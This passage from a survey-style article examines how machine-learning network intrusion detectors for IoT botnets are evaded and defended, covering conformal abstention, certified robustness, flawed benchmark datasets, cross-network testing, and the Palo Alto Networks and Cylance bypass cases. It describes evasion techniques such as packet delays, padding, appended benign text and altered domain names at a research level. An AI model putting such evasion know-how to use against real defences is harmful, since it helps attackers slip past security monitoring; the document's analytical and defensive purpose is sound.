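At 1%, an analyst spending five minutes on each alert would need about 840 hours to check them all. Blocking the flagged flows automatically would save that time but interrupt 10,000 legitimate connections.

The filter itself contributes even less. XGBoost caught 64 of the 100 attacks without it, so the filter adds ten. If all the false alarms come from the filter, it raises 1,000 of them for each extra attack caught. Debicha and colleagues say that their defence preserves performance on ordinary traffic because it doesn't change the detector, but a filter in front of a detector can raise false alarms of its own.

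A false-alarm rate of 1% is not an especially pessimistic assumption. Bunzel and Siwakoti set the timing autoencoder's threshold at the 99th percentile of clean traffic, so about 1% of clean windows exceed it by design. In a layered system, other checks could remove some false alarms before they reach a person.

### Letting the model abstain

Conformal prediction gives a detector a third option besides "malicious" and "benign": it can decline to answer. Yumlembam, Issac and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Botnet Detection by Mitigating Adversarial Attacks*, added it to a botnet detector. After training, the developer runs the model on separate, labelled flows and gives each a score:

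s = 1 − the probability the model gave to the correct label

The developer then chooses an acceptable error rate α and sorts the n scores from lowest to highest. The threshold q is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 999 flows and an α of 5%, that is the 950th score. For a new flow, the model keeps every label whose probability is at least 1 − q.

If q is 0.08, the model assigns a label only if that label's probability is at least 92%. It would label a flow malicious at 95%, but if the probabilities were 60% benign and 40% malicious, it would abstain and pass the flow to an analyst.

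Yumlembam and colleagues report that this method rejected 58.20% of the wrong predictions on the ISCX dataset and 98.94% on ISOT. Both datasets contain older botnets such as Zeus, which infected ordinary computers. The gap suggests that performance on one network is a poor predictor of performance on another. The method's practical value also depends on how many correct predictions the model rejects, since someone has to examine those too.

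The method guarantees that the labels it keeps will include the correct one at least 1 − α of the time, averaged over all traffic. If one flow in 10,000 is malicious and α is 5%, the guarantee can hold even if the model gets every attack wrong. Setting a separate threshold for each class would fix that, but the guarantee would still require new flows to resemble the ones used to set the thresholds. An attacker who deliberately alters traffic breaks this condition.

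Yumlembam and colleagues designed their attacks to fool a substitute neural network and did not account for the option to abstain. Abstaining makes evasion harder but doesn't prevent it, because an adaptive attacker can keep changing a flow until the model is confident that it is benign. Suppose the earlier linear detector abstained whenever its score fell between −0.1 and 0.1. The malicious flow's score would have to drop from 0.34 to −0.1, which requires changing each feature by 0.275 instead of 0.2125. Retraining the detector in the earlier example forced the attacker to make a change of the same size.

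### Certificates

Certified robustness is meant to end the cycle of new attacks and new defences. A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated region around an input can alter the model's label. The proof holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defence, so adaptive testing is unnecessary within that region.

The most flexible method is randomised smoothing. The defender adds random noise to a flow's features many times, classifies each noisy copy and takes the commonest label. A small change to the original flow can't affect the vote much, because the noisy copies of the old and new flows largely overlap. With ordinary bell-shaped noise and two labels, the certificate covers every change up to a distance of

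R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the amount of noise, p is a cautious estimate of the winning label's share of the vote, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into standard deviations. If σ is 0.25 and the winning label gets 97.7% of the vote, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2 and R is about 0.5.

This gives every feature the same radius, which suits pixels better than traffic. A model may tolerate large changes in duration but only tiny ones in packet count, and the most sensitive feature then limits all the others. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BARS*, therefore learn a different amount of noise for each feature. They tested the method on Kitsune and two other systems. These are the average radii across features:

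| System and traffic | Ordinary smoothing | BARS |
|---|---|---|
| Kitsune, benign traffic from its Mirai recording | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| ACID (a traffic classifier), Zeus and Ares botnets | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| ACID, DDoS attack | 0.14 | 0.19 |

The Kitsune result shows how far a benign flow can change before the detector raises a false alarm. An office worried about evasion needs to know how far a malicious flow can change and still be caught. Raising the alarm threshold enlarges the certified region around benign traffic, but it also brings malicious traffic closer to being labelled benign.

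Making the systems more robust did not always make them less accurate. Wang and colleagues retrained CADE, which looks for new kinds of traffic, on noisy copies of benign flows. CADE's false-alarm rate fell from 3.5% to 1.9%, and it missed no more attacks than before.

Smoothing takes a lot of computing, though. Each certificate used 10,000 noisy copies, and 1,000 certificates for Kitsune took about 20 seconds on a powerful graphics card. That is about 50 a second, or a tenth of the roughly 500 flows per second that Liu and colleagues give for one data-centre server.

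Wang and colleagues also used the radius as a warning sign, since altered flows tend to have a small one. With a fixed threshold, this check caught every altered botnet flow in one experiment, and 94.6% of its alarms were correct. But the attack targeted only the classifier. An attacker who knew about the radius check could push a flow deeper into the region classified as benign until its radius looked normal.

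*Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) cites the Shadow Attack, which alters images by more than the certified distance while keeping them natural-looking to a person. The model then issues a certificate for the wrong label. The certificate is still mathematically valid, because it guarantees only that nearby inputs get the same label, not that the label is right.

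### From certified features to certified packets

BARS certifies a region of feature values, but a botnet operator changes packets, which can move the features outside that region. In the earlier example, stretching the camera's flow from 2 to 2.6 seconds kept its packet count at 100 and lowered its rate from 50 to 38.5 packets per second. Suppose the certificate covers changes of at most 10 packets, 0.5 seconds and 15 packets per second. The packet count and rate stay within their limits, but the duration changes by 0.6 seconds, so the certificate no longer applies.

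The detector may still catch a flow whose features fall outside the certified region, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it. A single change by the sender, such as adding a pause or padding every packet, can shift several features by a large amount at once. Much of the certified region consists of records that no packets could produce. The certificate does apply to real traffic whose features stay inside the region, but the region's boundaries have little to do with which changes are easy or hard for the sender to make.

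Wang and colleagues ran their evasion attacks on feature values too, so their experiments don't show how often real packets would leave the region. *Robustness Certification for DNN-Based Network Traffic Classifiers via MARS* (2024) enlarges the region and supports several distance measures, but it still sets a radius for each feature.

In *CertTA* (2025), Yan, Liu and colleagues instead certify a model against the changes a sender actually makes, which are padding packets, delaying them and inserting dummy ones. The noise they add imitates all three changes, so the certified region covers combinations of them. Across six models and two datasets, they report much stronger guarantees against such attacks than earlier methods gave.

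A certificate in these terms is easier to compare with the delays a flood can tolerate and still hurt its target. If it covered all of those delays, the operator could not hide the attack by delaying packets, however much they knew about the detector. Otherwise, the operator could use delays longer than the certificate covered, and the office would have to rely on testing again.

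## Do laboratory results describe deployed security systems?

An office testing its own detector needs traffic that resembles what its cameras and any hijackers would send. Most of the experiments described so far relied on a few public traffic recordings. Researchers who checked those recordings found faults that distort both detection rates and attack success rates.

### Failed attacks and wrong labels

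In *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*, Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024) examined the raw packets of more than 65 kinds of attack across seven popular datasets and found that some of the attacks had failed. In ToN-IoT's backdoor class and Bot-IoT's data-theft class, for example, the attacking machines tried closed ports, where no program was listening.

A refused connection poorly represents the messages between a working bot and its command server. This weakens the earlier findings that Ennaji and colleagues' timing attack and Debicha and colleagues' substitute models succeeded against backdoor traffic.

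Many labels are also wrong. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) explains that dataset creators commonly label traffic by the time of an attack and the addresses of the attacker and victim, so anything else those machines send at that time can get the same label. In ToN-IoT's DoS class, 55% of the successful flows are DNS requests, which only look up a website's numeric address. *Investigation and rectification of NIDS datasets and standardized feature set derivation* (2022) reports similar errors in NF-ToN-IoT, a 14-feature version of the dataset, where some duplicate flows are also labeled as different attacks. If two identical flows have different labels, any model must get at least one wrong.

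Wrong labels can make an evasion attack look more effective than it is. If a dataset labels harmless DNS requests as malicious, a detector trained on it may learn to flag them. When an attacker alters one of these requests and the detector classifies it as benign, the result counts as a successful evasion, even though that classification is correct.

### Features that give the answer away

Flood and colleagues also trained random forests that could see only one feature. They scored them with F1, which combines precision with the detection rate:

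F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

On Bot-IoT, the best single feature gave an F1 of at least 0.98 for every class of attack. Such a feature may have nothing to do with the attack. The amount of data a machine offers to receive at the start of a connection identified floods from a tool called Hulk almost perfectly in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, but it identified none of the Hulk flows in CIC-IDS2017.

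In all seven datasets, the DoS attacks also hit fixed targets, which produced millions of nearly identical flows. A random split then puts near-copies of the same flow in both the training and test data. The audit did not include N-BaIoT, so it neither supports nor undermines scores on that dataset.

The time at which traffic was recorded can also reveal whether it is malicious. Flood and colleagues repeated a test of CADE, one of the systems in Wang and colleagues' experiments, without the time feature. Its F1 for infiltration attacks fell from 1.00 to 0.05. When they also corrected the labels, that F1 recovered to 0.996, but the F1 for password guessing fell to zero. Both the incorrect labels and the time feature had affected the original scores, and readers could not have identified these effects from the scores alone.

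Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, found the same problems in a new dataset, CyberFlowIoT-GICAP, which has 3.6 million flows from 126 recordings of attacks and a separate body of benign traffic. A single machine sent 99.5% of the attack flows, leaving aside ARP spoofing, and the creators recorded each kind of attack in its own period. Roy and Minu trained four models on different sets of features and tested them on recordings that the models had not seen. The scores are averages of the F1 for attacks and the F1 for benign traffic:

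| Model | All 75 features | 55 features of flow behaviour | Flow behaviour plus recording times |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 88.4% | 92.6% | 99.3% |
| Random forest | 89.1% | 92.6% | 97.4% |
| Neural network | 88.7% | 92.6% | 84.1% |
| Linear model | 89.9% | 90.6% | 90.6% |

The full set includes addresses, ports and protocol details but no recording times. Removing the addresses alone hardly changed the scores. All four models improved when Roy and Minu also removed the ports and protocol details, which suggests that the models had learned quirks of the testbed from them.

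Adding the recording times raised LightGBM's detection rate for ARP spoofing from 36% to 99.5%, because the model could learn when the spoofing took place. Testing on separate recordings did not prevent this, since the test recordings of each attack came from the same period as the training recordings.

The choice of test recordings affected scores far more than the choice among the three more complex models. On flow behaviour, the models' average scores were within 0.04 percentage points of each other, but each model's score had a standard deviation of 8.2 points across random choices of recordings. Results from only one such choice could easily make one design look better by chance.

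Splitting flows randomly, the usual method, raised LightGBM's attack detection rate by up to 14 points. But on flow behaviour, it lowered precision from 86.8% to 73.4%, and the overall score fell with it.

These mistakes also occur outside IoT research. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) studied 30 papers published over ten years at leading security conferences and found that evaluation errors were widespread. The errors they warn about include data snooping, in which information about the test data reaches the model during development, and spurious correlations like the ones above. Flood and colleagues reviewed 38 papers that used the seven datasets and found evidence that only a few research teams had looked at the raw packets. None of the papers mentioned the failed attacks.

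*Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) cites the audit by Flood and colleagues for the claim that dataset flaws correlate strongly with poor performance in operation. The audit doesn't fully support that claim, because it examined recordings and published methods, not detectors in use.

### When an evasion attack measures the dataset

A faulty dataset can make a sophisticated attack look necessary when a trivial one would do. Flood and colleagues compared a published white-box attack, AJSMA, with a simple edit of their own on UNSW-NB15, one of the datasets used to test NetDiffuser. Their edit relabelled every malicious flow as UDP and gave it a time-to-live typical of benign traffic. (Time-to-live is a counter that each router on the way lowers by one.)

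| Target | AJSMA | Simple edit |
|---|---|---|
| The neural network used to design the AJSMA changes | 100% | 100% |
| Other neural networks | 79% | 100% |
| Decision tree | 17% | 100% |

The figures are success rates. The comparison is approximate because the simple edit does not query a model, so Flood and colleagues could not repeat AJSMA's evaluation exactly. The edit worked because protocol and time-to-live alone separate benign from malicious flows in UNSW-NB15 with 98% accuracy. The machines that received attacks happened to run different operating systems from those that received benign traffic. On a real network this difference might not exist, in which case an attacker would gain nothing by imitating it.

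The edit also wouldn't produce working traffic. AJSMA's rules permit changing the protocol field in a record, but that doesn't turn a TCP attack into a UDP one.

Faulty data can also make detectors look harder to evade. In the exact search described earlier, tree ensembles trained on a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017 still caught about 99% of altered attacks. But all of that dataset's DoS attacks requested the same web page, so 97% of them drew a response within 1% of 11,595 bytes, a size that never occurred in benign traffic. Correcting the labels doesn't remove this pattern. Some of the distance between attack and benign traffic that made the trees hard to evade may therefore have come from the choice of page rather than from anything a flood must do.

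### The same detector on another network

Training a detector on one network and testing it on another is a more direct way to check whether its score holds on other networks. Atif and Ali (2026) did this in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* and also ran an evasion attack on the same models. They compared XGBoost with RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, which they adapted by training less than 1% of its weights. RoBERTa reads text, so they wrote each flow as a list of feature names and values.

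They used versions of UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 that have the same features, with equal numbers of benign and malicious flows. For the evasion attack, they moved each malicious flow part of the way towards the average benign flow:

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εμ

where x is the malicious flow, μ is the average benign flow and ε is the fraction of the distance. They kept packet counts whole and left fields such as the protocol unchanged. The table gives detection rates and false-alarm rates, some of them calculated from the published F1 and accuracy figures:

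| Test | XGBoost: detected | XGBoost: false alarms | RoBERTa: detected | RoBERTa: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on UNSW-NB15 | 99.9% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 0.8% |
| Trained on UNSW-NB15, tested on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 87.1% | 27.5% | 87.1% | 77.6% |
| Trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, tested on UNSW-NB15 | 3.9% | 2.9% | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Evasion on UNSW-NB15, most damaging ε for each model | 45.1% | 0.6% | 80.6% | 0.8% |

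Moving a detector to another network usually did more harm than the evasion attack. RoBERTa did worse after a move in either direction than it did under evasion. XGBoost missed almost every attack when moved from CSE-CIC-IDS2018 to UNSW-NB15, a much worse result than under evasion. The opposite move reduced XGBoost's detection less than evasion did but produced far more false alarms. On the 99,000 benign flows in the first section's example, XGBoost would raise about 27,000 false alarms and RoBERTa about 77,000, compared with 693 for the detector in that example.

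Even the 87.1% is probably too optimistic. Atif and Ali tried three sets of features and kept the one that gave XGBoost the best result on the second network. An office installing a detector has no labelled attacks from its own network to guide such a choice. With only the time-to-live features removed, XGBoost missed 96.6% of the attacks on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, even though its F1 on the network it was trained on was 0.997. Choosing features by XGBoost's results also favoured XGBoost over RoBERTa.

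The evasion figures could be too high or too low. Atif and Ali edited feature values directly, and real packets might not be able to produce some of them. They therefore call their results an upper bound on robustness, but impossible changes would make a detector look weaker than it is. But the attack also used no information from either model and applied the same ε to every flow. XGBoost's F1 was 0.62 at ε = 0.2 and 0.82 at ε = 0.4, so larger steps were sometimes less effective. An attacker who picked the best step for each flow would do at least as well as the table shows, and probably better.

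RoBERTa's apparent advantage against evasion also comes from a single training run. The model processed on the order of 100 flows per second, which would be too slow for a single data-centre server. XGBoost processed nearly 6,000 times as many.

### One weakness or two

These results raise the question of whether evasion is a separate flaw or just one way in which brittle models fail. The two failures look similar when written side by side:

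error after a move = average over the new network's flows of [1 if the label is wrong]

error under evasion = average over the old network's flows of [1 if any allowed δ makes the label wrong]

Circumstances change the traffic in the first case, while in the second someone searches for the most harmful change, at least to malicious flows.

Failure on new networks and failure against evasion plausibly share a cause. A model that identifies attacks by their time-to-live will fail on a network with different machines and against an attacker who sets the time-to-live. Frame length in Alani and colleagues' detector and the evenness of packets in the earlier example have the same defect. Removing such features should help with both problems.

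But a detector can cope with a new setting and still fail against an attack, or the reverse. Random changes barely moved the earlier linear detector's score, while a chosen change of the same size was enough to evade it. A detector could therefore work well in a hundred offices and still be easy to evade in each of them. In Atif and Ali's results, XGBoost coped better with the first move and RoBERTa with the attack, but this is weak evidence because of the choice of features and the single run.

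Some detector failures are easier for the owner to notice than others. If a newly installed detector raises many false alarms, an analyst can see that something is wrong. Successful evasion raises no alarms, and moving a detector to different traffic can also make it fail silently. Models moved from the CSE-CIC-IDS2018 dataset to UNSW-NB15, for example, flagged almost nothing. An office could check for silent failure by occasionally running a harmless imitation of a flood attack on its own network.

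It seems most useful to treat evasion as a form of brittleness that needs its own test. Better data would probably remove many easy evasions, but it would not show how the detector performs against an attacker who searches for the remaining ones.

### What can catch a flood that the model misses

Deployed detectors usually work alongside other defences. A company that filters DDoS attacks can check traffic in stages before it reaches a customer. Fixed rules discard malformed packets, reputation lists block addresses that recently took part in attacks, and rate limits cap how much one source, or all sources together, can send. A learned model is most useful for attacks that these checks miss, such as a flood of web requests that resemble ordinary visits.

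An internet provider carries the traffic that leaves its customers' homes, so it can compare the destinations in its flow records with lists of known command servers and look for sudden rises in outbound traffic. Because it knows which addresses it has assigned to each customer, it can also drop packets with forged source addresses without a machine-learning model.

Suppose 100,000 cameras each send 20 packets per second, few enough for the detector in each home to label the traffic benign. The target still receives two million packets per second. A limit on the total catches the attack however natural each camera's traffic looks, though it may also block ordinary visitors. If nothing catches the attack, the target's owner will still notice when the server stops responding.

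Adding layers helps less when the same change to an attack can evade more than one of them. If 40% of altered floods get past a model and 10% get past a rate limit, 4% would get past both, assuming the two fail independently. But a botnet operator who slows each device to fool the model also makes the flood more likely to stay under the limit, so the share that gets past both could be as high as 10%, though a slower flood does less damage.

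### Loud floods and quiet commands

Traffic that nobody complains about is harder to protect against. If a detector misses an order from a command server to a camera, the camera keeps working and its owner has no reason to investigate. Roy and Minu's results show how differently models treat loud and quiet traffic. These are detection rates from flow behaviour alone:

| Attack | LightGBM | Random forest | Neural network | Linear model |
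|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 99.94% | 99.96% | 99.89% | 94.01% |
| Network scans | 99.92% | 99.96% | 99.83% | 91.91% |
| Password guessing | 92.75% | 98.41% | 66.03% | 28.82% |
| ARP spoofing | 35.66% | 35.66% | 35.52% | 35.48% |
| DNS beaconing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In DNS beaconing, malware keeps in touch with its operator through what look like ordinary lookups of internet addresses. The beacons in this test needed no disguise, because each was a normal-looking request of 60 to 80 bytes. The recordings contained 1,611 of them among about 1.07 million benign flows. If a model caught every beacon but also flagged 1% of the benign flows, only 13% of its alarms would be real.

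The scans were fast sweeps with a standard tool, so their high detection rates don't show that a model would catch a patient scanner.

The 0% detection rate for beacons may rest on very few examples. With all 75 features, three of the models caught 27.78% of beacons on average, with a standard deviation of 4.81 points. Rates of 25%, 25% and 33.3% in the three runs would produce exactly those figures, which suggests that the test sets were small. Roy and Minu believe that the models had memorised the attacker's address. That is possible, but restricting the models to flow behaviour also removed ports and protocol details, which could also explain the drop.

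They recommend analysing many flows together, though they did not test this. If a camera looks up the same unusual domain name every ten minutes, the pattern shows only in hours of traffic. The longest of N-BaIoT's five time windows covers one minute, so a detector using those features would process each lookup separately.

Attackers have long used this kind of cover without machine learning. *Application Layer Protocol*, an entry in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue of attackers' methods, describes how they embed commands in web traffic to blend in with existing traffic. The security company Palo Alto Networks proposes catching hidden communication by combining evidence from the network with evidence from the infected machine, an approach that suits office computers better than cheap cameras.

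### Palo Alto Networks' tests

Palo Alto Networks also tested how easily command traffic could evade a learned detector, and MITRE included the test in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on machine learning. According to an early version of the record (keithmanville, 2020, *added palo alto case-studies*), the company's researchers trained a model on about 33 million benign and 27 million malicious web-request headers. The model detected about 99% of malicious headers, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.01%.

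The researchers then removed header fields that command traffic doesn't normally need, queried the model and adjusted the headers until it labelled them benign with more than 80% confidence. Malware could make such changes itself, so this test is more realistic than editing a flow record. But the record of the test gives no overall success rate, and the target was a model built to resemble the company's product, with similar training data and performance, so the test doesn't show how often these headers would have got past the product or any other defences around it.

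The company's second test concerns botnets directly. Some botnet malware generates long lists of domain names and tries them until it finds its command server, so blocking one name achieves little. The researchers tested a public neural network that recognises such names, using about 50 million names from 64 botnet families. It was more than 70% accurate on only 16 families. Inserting one string into each name reduced its accuracy to below 25% on all 16.

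A botnet operator chooses the names, so this change requires no knowledge of anyone's network, and the malware still works as long as the operator registers names from the new list. The researchers say the technique can evade almost any detector of this kind, but they report results for only one public model, which already performed poorly on three quarters of the families.

Palo Alto Networks has also tried to harden its products. Its threat research group, Unit 42, used real traffic and AI-generated data to adversarially train a detector for command traffic from PowerShell Empire, a tool made for authorised security tests. The group expects the detector to counter evasion effectively. As with other adversarial training, its effectiveness depends on whether an attacker's changes resemble the ones used in training.

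### The Cylance bypass

The other well-known case involved a deployed product, CylancePROTECT, an antivirus program from BlackBerry's Cylance business that used a neural network to classify files rather than traffic. In July 2019, the security firm Skylight Cyber showed that adding text from a harmless program to the end of a malicious file could make the network label the file benign. The malware still ran because the file's code was unchanged.

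Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) reports bypassing Cylance's antivirus with all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019 and with nearly 90% of a sample of 384. CERT/CC's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives the reported bypass rate as about 85% and the rate in Cylance's own tests as 50%. CERT/CC judged that an attacker would need little effort at either rate.

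Skylight Cyber had a copy of the product and could study the model inside it, which an outsider attacking a private network detector cannot do.

The company released a patch on 21 July, three days after the disclosure, and installed it automatically. BlackBerry (2019) says the fix added tampering checks, enabled the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. CERT/CC published its note on 1 August, and the U.S. cybersecurity agency CISA repeated the warning the next day in *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019).

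BlackBerry denied that the bypass was universal. It said the technique got past one component in certain circumstances, and pointed to the product's other protections, such as memory defence and script control. Skylight Cyber, however, had run altered malware on machines protected by Cylance and reported that nothing else stopped it. A product's other layers may therefore not catch what its model misses.

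The two sides also disagreed about how much the patch achieved. BlackBerry's *bypass remediation independently validated* (2019) reports that SE Labs, a testing firm, tried the original technique and some additional ones on the updated product, and that the product caught every altered file. BlackBerry requested the test and doesn't say how many files SE Labs used. On 7 September, Skylight Cyber said the bypass still worked on the home edition, though it had been unable to check the business edition.

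CERT/CC expected the patch to block the particular text that Skylight Cyber had used and to make similar tricks harder to find, but thought the remaining features "almost certainly" left an attacker enough freedom to evade detection. It based this judgment on attacks against similar models in areas such as facial recognition, not on a test of the patched product. Jonathan Spring co-wrote both this note and the later CERT/CC work on systemic weakness, so the note isn't independent support for that work.

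The case partly supports each view of evasion. The heavy weight on one program's text was a local fault that Cylance could remove in days, but CERT/CC considers the tendency to rely on such details systemic. It advised developers to keep using signatures and rules alongside machine learning.

### Evidence of use by criminals

Security researchers carried out both the Palo Alto Networks tests and the Cylance bypass, so neither is a confirmed case of a botnet operator using adversarial machine learning. CERT/CC's note mentions no criminal use of the Cylance bypass, although Skylight Cyber's publication made it easy to copy. In 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues found no incident caused by adversarial examples in the public database they checked.

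The lack of a confirmed case of adversarial evasion is only weak evidence that it never happens, because a detector that labels a malicious flow benign creates no alert to investigate. If investigators later obtain the malware, they may find that it pads packets to a certain length or waits a certain time between them, but the code won't necessarily show whether the operator found those values with a substitute model, by trial and error or by guessing.
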